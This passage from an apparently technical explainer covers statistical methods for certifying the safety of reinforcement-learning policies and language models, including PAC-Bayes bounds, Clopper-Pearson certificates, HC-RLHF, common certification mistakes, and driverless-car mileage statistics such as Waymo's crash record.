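None of these bounds covers the shift gap, so Majumdar and colleagues also prove a version for a limited shift. It assumes that the new distribution $D'$ satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(D'\|D)\le B$, where $D$ is the training distribution and somebody has to supply $B$. Looking only at whether the robot failed cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the failure rates $c$ under $D$ and $c'$ under $D'$ must satisfy $\mathrm{kl}(c'\|c)\le B$. The method bounds $c$ as before, then takes the largest $c'$ that this inequality permits.

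In their example, the obstacles had an average radius of 0.49 metres in the training environments and 0.60 metres in the new ones. Because the researchers had written both generators, they could calculate the exact divergence, which was 0.0819. The robot's true collision rate in the new environments was about 8% in every case below.

| Training environments | Bound from the old distribution, allowing for the shift | Bound from the new distribution |
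|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 9.6% |

Allowing for even a small shift nearly triples the bound, from the 6.6% that 10,000 environments gave for the old distribution alone. More data can't remove this increase. If the designers knew the old collision rate of about 5.6% exactly, the formula would still give 17%.

Outside a simulator, it is hard to see how anyone would know $B$. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of offices or of hospitals. If even a few hospitals contain something that no office could contain, the divergence is infinite. Comparing known features gives only a lower limit on the divergence, because differences that nobody measured can raise it further. For example, if 1% of offices and 20% of hospitals have ramps, $B$ must be at least 0.43, which would raise the bound from 6.6% to 39%. A buyer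 could try to estimate $B$ from a large sample of hospitals, but would do better to train the robot in them. In the table, 500 environments from the new distribution gave a tighter bound than 10,000 from the old one.

The formula is more useful for finding the largest shift at which the bound is still acceptable. If the bound for offices is 6.6% and the buyer can accept 10%, $B$ can be at most 0.008, a tenth of the shift in the example. Few buyers could be confident that their building differs so little from the offices.

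### Dependent steps and the mixing time

Zitouni and colleagues work on the episode gap, where the environment stays the same and only the episodes are new. Their theorem, in the 2026 version of the paper, gives a lower limit on a randomised policy's expected discounted return. It takes the average return in $T$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps and subtracts

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\min}(1-\gamma^{2H})}{(1-\gamma^2)\,T}\Big(\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}+\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\Big)}.$$

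Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, and $\tau_{\min}$ is the mixing time multiplied by a factor of at least 4. The derivation starts from how much the average return could change if a single step had gone differently, then uses a concentration inequality for Markov chains in place of Hoeffding's. The data needed for the new bound grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$, whereas earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning needed data that grew as $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is 100 million.

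The new theorem gives a much smaller margin when the environment mixes quickly, but it doesn't help when mixing is slow. The experiments used $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 episodes of 500 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is about 99. With a KL divergence of 10, the theorem's margin is about 5 for $\tau_{\min}=4$, 25 for $\tau_{\min}=100$ and 80 for $\tau_{\min}=1{,}000$. Using the bound from the start of this section and counting each episode as one sample gives a margin of about 27 whatever the mixing time.

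Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm called PB-SAC. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and others, the critics, estimate the return that will follow. The posterior is a normal distribution centred on the actor's current weights. After every 20,000 steps of ordinary training, PB-SAC does the following:

- It records 100 new episodes with the current policy and estimates the mixing time from how quickly rewards stop being correlated.
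- It adjusts the posterior to improve the bound, using one part of the episodes, and computes the bound with the rest.
- It freezes the actor and retrains the critics on 256 policies drawn from the new posterior. Without this step, performance dropped after every update.

From time to time, the method also moves the prior towards the posterior to keep the KL divergence small. The bounds remain valid because each uses episodes recorded after its prior was set. Recording 100 episodes of 500 steps takes an extra 50,000 steps, two and a half times as many as the training between updates.

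On four simulated walking and running tasks, PB-SAC earned returns similar to those of ordinary SAC, and its lower limits rose as the policies improved. On the two-legged "cheetah" running task, the limits became informative within 100,000 steps. These limits stayed meaningful even when Zitouni and colleagues fixed the mixing time at 1,000, which they consider a conservative overestimate.

There are several reasons not to treat these limits as proved. If the estimated mixing time is too low, the bound can be false. PB-SAC reduces this risk by checking several signals and keeping the highest estimate so far, but no theorem limits the remaining error. The recorded episodes also come from one policy, so PB-SAC reweights them to estimate the returns of the others. The proof covers weights that are at most the true ratio between the two policies' probabilities, but the implementation normalises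 the weights across the sample, which can push some above that ratio. A run of a million steps also produces about 50 bounds at 90% confidence each, so we should expect up to five to be wrong even if every assumption holds.

Assumptions about dependence are easy to get wrong. An earlier PAC-Bayes algorithm, by Tasdighi and colleagues, assumes that a critic's errors form a Markov chain, meaning that the next error depends only on the present one. Zitouni and colleagues give a counterexample with four states. Two of them produce the same error of 0, but one always leads to an error of +1 and the other to an error of −1, so the present error is not enough to predict the next.

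In their work on PB-SAC, Zitouni and colleagues use "safety" to mean that a policy's measured return reliably predicts its future return, not that the policy avoids harm. A robot that earns its return by pushing through crowds could therefore have an excellent certificate.

### Adding a shield

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) combines a PAC-Bayes bound with a shield. The robot has one policy for reaching a target and a backup policy for keeping away from obstacles. A network trained alongside the backup policy predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes a proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. If the predicted distance is too small, the backup policy takes over.

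Training has two stages, which supply the prior and the posterior. In the first, the robot learns in simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture. Both policies' weights then stay fixed. The target policy also receives a short list of random numbers, 20 in the simpler tests, and takes different routes around the furniture depending on the list. In the second stage, Hsu and colleagues train only the distribution of these numbers, in 1,000 simulated rooms with realistic layouts. Because only this distribution changes, the KL divergence stays small even though the networks are large.

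| | Bound at 99% confidence | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, with shield | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Target reached without collision, with shield | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| No collision, without shield | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Target reached without collision, without shield | 29.7% | 36.6% | 43.3% |

(The paper's text describes the improvement in the bounds with the figures for new simulated rooms, so readers should rely on its table.)

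The shield raised the guarantee by improving the policy, but the gap between the bound and the measured rate didn't shrink. Unlike a shield that relies on a known model, this one has no proof of its own. It doesn't need one because the bound treats the shielded robot as a single policy, so the shield's mistakes show up as collisions in the training rooms and lower the bound.

The second row also provides the required usefulness guarantee. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its target without touching anything on the way, so a single number limits both collisions and failures to reach the target.

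As a safety guarantee, though, 70.8% is poor, because it allows a collision in 29% of rooms. The robot did collide in about a fifth of the new simulated rooms. The real trials consisted of three runs in each of ten locations in one university building. The experimenters chose locations that resembled the simulated rooms rather than sampling them at random from a population. In one location, the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the middle of the room, and all three runs ended without a collision but without reaching the target. Hsu and colleagues assume no shift between the second stage and real use. They argue that the certificate is still useful if there is a slight shift, but their bound doesn't allow for one.

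### Randomised policies, average costs and the choice of prior

A PAC-Bayes bound describes a robot that draws a new policy for each environment, but most makers would rather draw one policy and install it in every robot. Suppose half of the policies in the posterior never hit anyone and the other half hit someone in 24% of buildings. The average is 12%, so a bound of 13.6% is true, but a maker who draws one policy has a 50% chance of getting one with the 24% rate. For classifiers, a majority vote can replace the random draw. This is harder to do for steering. If half of the policies pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, averaging their commands drives the robot into it. A simple solution is to draw one policy and certify it with fresh test episodes.

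The bound also limits only an average over environments. A failure rate of 12% might mean that the robot has a 12% chance of failing in any building, or that it always fails in 12% of buildings and never in the rest. The difference matters to somebody who owns one building. Most makers also can't use the bound to show that a failure rate is very low. At 99% confidence, a bound of one in a million requires at least about 13.5 million environments, even if no policy in the prior ever fails. Each episode in the obstacle simulation took about 0.01 seconds, so running that many would take less than two days, but no maker could test a robot in that many real buildings.

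Majumdar and colleagues think a better prior could tighten their bounds, and they suggest building in a physical model or learning the prior from a human expert. Designers can also train the prior on other data, as Hsu and colleagues did, as long as none of it comes from the environments used to compute the bound. They can try 20 priors and report the best result if they divide $\delta$ by 20, which adds only about 3 to the complexity term. But if they adjust the prior after seeing which policies do well in the training environments, the theorem no longer applies. A buyer can't tell from the published number whether this happened, so they have to ask where the prior came from.

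## Certifying a finished policy with fresh test episodes

A maker can freeze a single policy, whether drawn from a PAC-Bayes posterior or trained in any other way, run it in new test episodes and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate from those episodes alone. This bound is called a *certificate*, and it has no complexity term. The union bound and the KL divergence both account for the training data's influence on the choice of policy. Fresh episodes had no influence on that choice, so the certificate only has to hold for one policy. With the union bound, a network with a million parameters needed about 4.4 billion training environments for a margin of 0.05. Once the network is frozen, 600 fresh environments with one episode in each give the same margin, and a steering rule with two parameters would need the same number.

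Everything that affects the policy's behaviour has to be frozen, including the shield's threshold and the camera software. If a robot keeps learning after the test, its certificate doesn't cover the updated policy.

### Counting failures

When each episode either fails or succeeds, the best-known exact method is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*. For every possible failure rate $p$, it asks how likely $k$ or fewer failures in $n$ episodes would be. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability has fallen to $\delta$:

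$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

The limit falls below the true failure rate only if the test episodes produced improbably few failures for that rate, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

With no failures, the limit is roughly the $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ derived earlier. At 95% confidence that is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. So 300 clean episodes support a limit of 1%. (Far lower limits need more episodes than most testers can run.) The advantage over Hoeffding's inequality is largest when failures are rare:

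| Failures in 1,000 episodes | Clopper-Pearson limit at 95% | Hoeffding limit at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 13.9% |

A good policy can still fail certification by bad luck. A robot that fails in 0.5% of deliveries has only a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. A test of 3,000 deliveries can allow up to 20 failures and still certify a limit of 1%, and the same robot passes it with a probability of about 92%. Testers should therefore plan the test around the failure rate they expect rather than assume there will be no failures.

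They should also choose the number of episodes in advance. In *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies whose makers keep the workings secret, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) list the number of episodes needed to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two, 132 with three and 2,275 with a hundred. To save effort, they suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible.

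Following this advice with the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound breaks the guarantee. A policy that fails in just over 5% of episodes has just under a 10% chance of passing any one of these tests. But if testers start with 45 episodes and extend the test to 77, 105 and 132 whenever the policy has not yet passed, its chance of passing at some point is about 20%. Testers who want to check four times can keep the guarantee by allowing each check an error probability of 2.5%.

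### Costs that vary in size

Counting failures ignores how bad each one was, but for graded costs Hoeffding's margin depends only on the maximum cost $C$ and the number of episodes. The *empirical Bernstein bound* also uses the sample variance $\hat V$. With average cost $\hat c$ over $n$ episodes, the upper limit is

$$\hat c+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7C\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

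The maximum cost now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

The robot that touches someone for one step in every second delivery could have up to 1,000 contact steps in a single delivery. After 1,000 deliveries, Hoeffding's margin is 39 contact steps and the empirical Bernstein margin is 8.7, both far too large to check a budget of 0.5. After 100,000 deliveries the margins are 3.9 and 0.09, so only the Bernstein bound is tight enough to check whether a robot keeps to such a budget. But the Bernstein margin is the larger of the two when the number of contact steps varies a great deal between deliveries. If half of the first 1,000 deliveries had no contact and the other half had 1,000 steps of it, the Bernstein margin would be 52, against Hoeffding's 39.

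*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) compared these bounds on simulated running and walking. The empirical Bernstein bound tended to be tightest with many episodes. With few episodes, the best choice was often a bound that puts an error band around the whole distribution of returns. Hoeffding's inequality was never the best. Testers have to pick one bound beforehand or divide $\delta$ among those they try.

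A badly chosen reward range can make a usefulness guarantee uninformative. In one test by GS and colleagues, a policy earned an average return of 26 over 10,000 episodes, but the Hoeffding lower limit was −273. The gap implies that they assumed a range of 20,000 for total reward. Counting how often the policy reached its goal gave a far more informative limit from the same episodes.

### Certificates for new environments

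All of these limits apply to new episodes from the population that the testers sampled. To cover new buildings, testers have to sample buildings, and they will usually run many deliveries in each. Schnitzer and colleagues use such data to guarantee, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the policy's average performance reaches a threshold $B$ in at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of new tasks. A task here is a whole environment, including its dynamics and goal. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, this guarantee shows whether failures could be concentrated in a few buildings.

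*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) had already given guarantees for unseen environments from the same distribution, under several definitions of safety. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, that analysis assumes that the policy's true performance in each sampled task is known exactly. Testers in a real building can only estimate it. Suppose a delivery robot must succeed 99% of the time, but its true success rate in one building is 98%. It still has a 36% chance of completing 50 test deliveries there without a failure, and a tester who treated that perfect record as the true success rate would wrongly conclude that the robot meets the threshold in that building.

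The newer method removes this assumption in two steps. Testers run $m$ episodes in each of $n$ sampled tasks, and for each task they compute a lower limit on average performance that is wrong with probability at most $\beta$. They then count the tasks whose lower limit is below $B$. If there are $k$ of these, $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=K}^{n-k}\binom{n-k}{i}(1-\beta)^i\beta^{n-k-i}-\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\Big)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

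The sum on the left is the probability that at least $K$ of the remaining $n-k$ lower limits are correct. The sum on the right is the one in the Clopper-Pearson bound, applied to tasks instead of episodes. Testers may try every $K$ and keep the best result, because dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ accounts for this choice.

In the grid-world test by Schnitzer and colleagues, the agent had to cross one of two slippery bridges, and the chance of slipping differed between tasks. They sampled 200 tasks and ran 1,000 episodes in each, with $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$. They also certified policies for running, walking and a navigation problem with changing instructions, using between 50 tasks with 100 episodes each and 200 tasks with 1,000 each. To check the results, they estimated the true share of tasks above each threshold from 10 million further episodes per environment. The certified share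 was always below this estimate and often close to it.

Suppose all 200 lower limits reach the threshold. The equation has no solution for $K=200$ or $K=199$, because with $\beta=0.0001$ the chance of one or two wrong limits among 200 is too high. The best choice is $K=198$, which gives $\varepsilon=7.15\%$, so the certificate covers 92.9% of new tasks. It would cover 97.7% if the true performance in each task were known.

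Most of this difference is avoidable. A task below the threshold can pass its own test only if its lower limit is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\beta$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tasks are below the threshold, the chance that 200 random tasks all pass is therefore at most $(1-\varepsilon(1-\beta))^{200}$. Setting this equal to 0.01 again gives 97.7%. More generally, testers can score each task as a pass or a failure, apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to the number of failures, and divide the result by $1-\beta$.

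This simpler calculation also works with a much larger $\beta$. With $\beta=0.05$, the certificate still covers 97.6% of tasks. If a robot may touch someone in at most 1% of deliveries in a building, testers then need about 300 contact-free deliveries per building, instead of about 920 with $\beta=0.0001$. But buildings are usually harder to find than deliveries, and the larger $\beta$ doesn't reduce the number of buildings needed.

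The certificate doesn't limit what happens in the remaining tasks, where the robot might fail every time. Someone who will use the robot only once in a new building needs a limit on the next episode instead. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the standard bounds then allow only one episode per sampled task, because episodes from the same task are not independent. If the robot makes one delivery in each of 200 buildings without a failure, the probability that its next delivery in a new building fails is at most 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

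### Algorithms that test their own result

Testing can also be part of the training algorithm. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$. Later work extended this idea to constraints on safety and fairness under the name *Seldonian algorithms*. A typical one works as follows:

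1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to train a candidate, with a stricter constraint than the real one so that the candidate is likely to pass.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper limit on how far the candidate exceeds the permitted harm.
4. Return the candidate if this limit is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, with "no solution found" counted as safe. It does not mean that 95% of the returned policies are safe. If a maker's training method produces only unsafe candidates and $\delta$ is 5%, up to 5 runs in 100 may return a policy, all of them unsafe, so the share of runs that end without a solution matters. A maker who keeps retraining until something passes also loses the guarantee. With ten unsafe candidates, each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes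 can be as high as 40%.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied this design to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, starts from pairs of responses that people have compared for helpfulness and, separately, for harm. One network learns to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The algorithm trains the language model to be helpful while keeping the average harm score, plus a margin for sampling error, below a threshold. It then runs the safety test on held-back prompts. They used it to train Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B.

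To check the guarantee, they ran 30 trials with the smallest model, $\delta=0.1$ and 1,000 training samples per trial. None returned an unsafe model. Thirty independent trials would be just enough to support the claim, since no failures in 30 puts an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. But each trial resampled the same data, so the trials were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

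The stricter constraint seems to help. Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the margin or the final test, at five thresholds. Both produced safe models at the three loosest thresholds, but only HC-RLHF did so at the two strictest, though with a single run for each. HC-RLHF wasn't less helpful either. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts, it judged HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30.

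The proof assumes that the average harm score in the test data follows a normal distribution. This is usually a reasonable approximation for large samples, but not when harm is rare and severe. A robot that fails in 1% of deliveries has a 37% chance of completing 100 deliveries without a failure. If it does, the sample variance is zero, and a method based on the normal distribution sets the upper limit on the failure rate at zero, whereas Clopper-Pearson gives 3%. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for bounded scores.

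They also assume that people will send the model the same kinds of prompts as in the test. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

The safety test limits the average score from the cost model, not harm itself. Scores can be negative, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones. The zero point is also arbitrary, because the cost model learned only from differences in score between two responses to the same prompt, and adding 5 to every score would leave those differences unchanged. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. An average score below zero therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody checks it against human judgements.

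### Testing a supplier's policy

A buyer can run a policy without seeing its weights or training data, and CORE-RL needs only a program that takes observations and returns actions. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or its total cost exceeds a budget, so a policy can't pass by doing nothing.

GS and colleagues tried this on twelve policies, one for each combination of four training algorithms and three simulated tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that maximise reward, and their "Lagrangian" versions also penalise cost and adjust the penalty during training. Every policy ran for 10,000 episodes under normal conditions and 10,000 more in each of many configurations with disturbances. A policy passed a configuration if the upper limit on its failure rate was at most 5%. The 90% confidence level applied jointly to all the configurations in one group, usually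 nine. Here are five of the twelve results without disturbances:

| Task and algorithm | Missed the goal | Exceeded the cost budget | Failed either way | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | pass |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | fail |
| Point robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | fail |
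| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |

Only two of the twelve policies passed. The ant trained with TRPO would have done well in a test of performance alone, and the PPO-Lagrangian policy would have passed a test of safety alone.

A fail means only that the test episodes didn't prove the policy safe enough. The car narrowly failed with an observed failure rate of 4.6%, but the same policy passed with 4.4% when random noise disturbed its actions. The noise probably didn't make the car safer, since chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size. If the true failure rate is 4.6%, the policy would need roughly 37,000 episodes for a 90% chance of passing.

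The choice of budget had a far larger effect than sampling error. GS and colleagues trained the Lagrangian policies to keep their *average* cost below 25 per episode, but the test allowed a cost of 100. With a test budget of 25, the upper limits for the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies would have averaged between 46% and 80%, even in the group with the smallest disturbances. The owner of a building has to set the budget before seeing the results, because raising it until the policy passes would make the test certify very little.

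Observation noise was much more damaging than action noise. At the lower of the two levels tested, it raised the failure rate of the best point-robot policy from 2.9% to 38.9%. GS and colleagues use the configurations that a policy passes to map out its *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which it is fit for use, but the certificates cover only the noise levels tested, not those in between. Each algorithm also produced only one policy per task, so the results certify those policies, not the algorithms.

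### Changing a policy that has already passed

A new version of a policy normally needs a new test. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, show how to limit its failure rate before running it at all, starting from a base policy with a certificate. The probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, actions and transitions, and a change of policy affects only the actions. If the new policy never makes any action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the base policy does, no episode of $T$ steps can become more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all unsafe episodes gives

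$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\le\varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T.$$

At each step, a program replaces the new policy's distribution over actions with the closest one that satisfies the ratio. Because the limit holds for every policy filtered this way, it also covers episodes while the new policy is still learning. The environment must stay the same, and the base policy must act with some randomness, because the filtered policy can't take any action that the base policy never takes.

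The bound grows very quickly with episode length. For a delivery of 1,000 steps, $\alpha$ can be at most 1.0007, even if the permitted failure rate is doubled. Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a danger zone, and shortened the episodes to at most 21 steps. About 10,000 episodes bounded the base policy's failure rate at 0.9%. With $\alpha=1.12$, the bound for the new policy rose to about 10%, while the average time to the goal fell only from 14.0 steps to 13.7.

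The limit from the ratio bound reached 1 at around $\alpha=1.25$ and became vacuous, while a limit from 1,000 test episodes stayed near 2.5% over that whole range. In *SPoRt*, a policy trained with the filter in place kept a limit of about 2.5% even at $\alpha=100$, and reached the goal in 12.0 steps. A policy trained without regard to safety and then filtered became much more dangerous as $\alpha$ grew. The ratio bound is therefore useful mainly for deciding whether a small change is safe enough to try, since fresh test episodes give a far better limit once the policy is running.

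### How certificates go wrong

*Reusing test episodes after changing the policy* is probably the easiest mistake to make in a simulator, because a simulator can replay the same scenarios exactly. A robot that fails in 2% of deliveries will fail in about 6 of 300 recorded scenarios. If the engineers patch its behaviour in those six and run the 300 again, the robot completes them all and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate, although it may still fail in nearly 2% of new deliveries. A jump in the failure rate on scenarios the engineers haven't seen is the sign of this mistake. A buyer can ask how many versions of the policy the engineers ran on the test set before the certified one.

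Test results can be used to improve a policy, but certifying the improved policy then requires new test episodes, run after the retraining. For example, in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) find the situations where their safety bounds leave the most uncertainty, generate more of them, and train the policy on those.

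*Treating episodes from one environment as independent environments* makes the sample look much larger than it is. Suppose the robot can't detect glass doors, and 5% of buildings have one on its route. Testers who run 50 clean deliveries in each of 20 buildings might report an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate in new buildings, based on 1,000 clean episodes. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 buildings has such a door. Using the number of buildings as the sample size gives a limit of 14%. A test report makes this mistake if its claim is about new environments but its formula uses the number of episodes as the sample size. Any failures will often come from just a few buildings.

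If a maker tests many policies without a correction and publishes only the winner, the certificate looks the same as a valid one. The sign of this is that the winner does worse when retested. For a hundred candidates with 300 episodes each, a clean record supports a limit of 2.5%, not 1%. It often takes less testing to use the first round only to choose the winner, then run 300 fresh episodes with that policy alone. CORE-RL's correction covers the configurations within a group for one policy, so a buyer who picked the best of the twelve policies would need a further correction or a new test.

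Finally, an *unreliable failure detector* can invalidate any of these calculations. If a bumper switch registers only half of the robot's contacts with people, a certified limit of 1% on recorded failures allows a true rate of 2%. If the switch never registers contact with loose clothing, running more episodes won't reveal the problem. People can find the missed contacts by watching video of randomly chosen episodes that were recorded as failure-free.

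Testers can also stage contacts and count how many the switch catches. If it catches all of 50, its miss rate is at most 5.8% at 95% confidence, and the limit on true failures rises only from 1% to 1.06%. The new limit combines two 95% confidence bounds, so it holds with at least 90% confidence, provided the staged contacts resemble those that happen in use.

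## Estimating failures too rare to count

Three hundred deliveries without a failure are enough to certify that a robot's failure rate is below 1%, but certifying a rate below one in a million takes about three million. The problem is far larger for driverless cars, because even careless human drivers rarely kill anyone.

### The volume of testing

In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people and injured 77 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do at least as well:

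| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, if the test produces none | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is the same as for humans | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below that for humans, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row applies the rule of three again (3 divided by the failure rate), and is a minimum because it assumes a test with no failures. The third row allows for bad luck by requiring an 80% chance that the test succeeds. If the cars were only 5% better than humans, showing that their death rate is lower would take 215 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that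 test-driving alone cannot show, before the cars go on sale, that they are safe enough.

Aircraft software has to meet stricter limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the average wait for one failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, even one failure per billion hours means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

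Engineers can extrapolate from their progress in removing bugs, using what statisticians call a *reliability growth model*, but this is unlikely to make the test short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

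Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network is probably riskier, since an update that removes one failure can change the policy's behaviour everywhere.

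Newer methods that let the user choose any failure probability still need the data to support it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, combine a network that classifies situations as safe or unsafe with an optimiser that keeps the estimated risk of each action below the user's threshold. They describe the required amount of labelled test data as inversely proportional to the threshold, but their theorem gives a less favourable bound. The data needed to keep the classifier's error probability below $\alpha$ is at most a constant times $\alpha^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements the system takes. With ten measurements, halving $\alpha$ could take 1,024 times as much data.

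### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is very close to the mileage in the first row of RAND's table. RAND was still right that no company could drive that far before release. Waymo collected these miles by carrying paying passengers among other road users, so the public took part in the test.

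Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about 183 such crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers. With so many crashes, chance alone cannot explain the difference. If we treat the human rate as exactly known and the crashes as independent, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79%.

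The human crash rate is less certain than Waymo's crash count. Waymo has to report every injury crash, but people leave many unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but has no data to adjust for the time of day.

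*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports this finding. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than humans and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. The reduction varied widely between cities, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small.

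At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, so even a record with none would only just give 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher. But Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car and died. The motorcyclist may have been entirely to blame, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human benchmark also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the mileage needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 rises from 275 million to 435 million.

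This comparison is only rough. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. It also counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, whereas a fleet's record counts the crashes its own cars were in. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A fair benchmark for deaths would therefore be the rate at which human-driven cars are involved in fatal crashes on similar streets. Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for one to be statistically significant.

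A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below 1.09 per 100 million miles, a test of 578 million miles could allow two deaths and would have an 87% chance of passing. Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. The fleet was adding about 17 million miles a month, and at that pace it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027.

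In the meantime, the best evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had (about 3 instead of 58). Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced each driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results make a low death rate plausible, but reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

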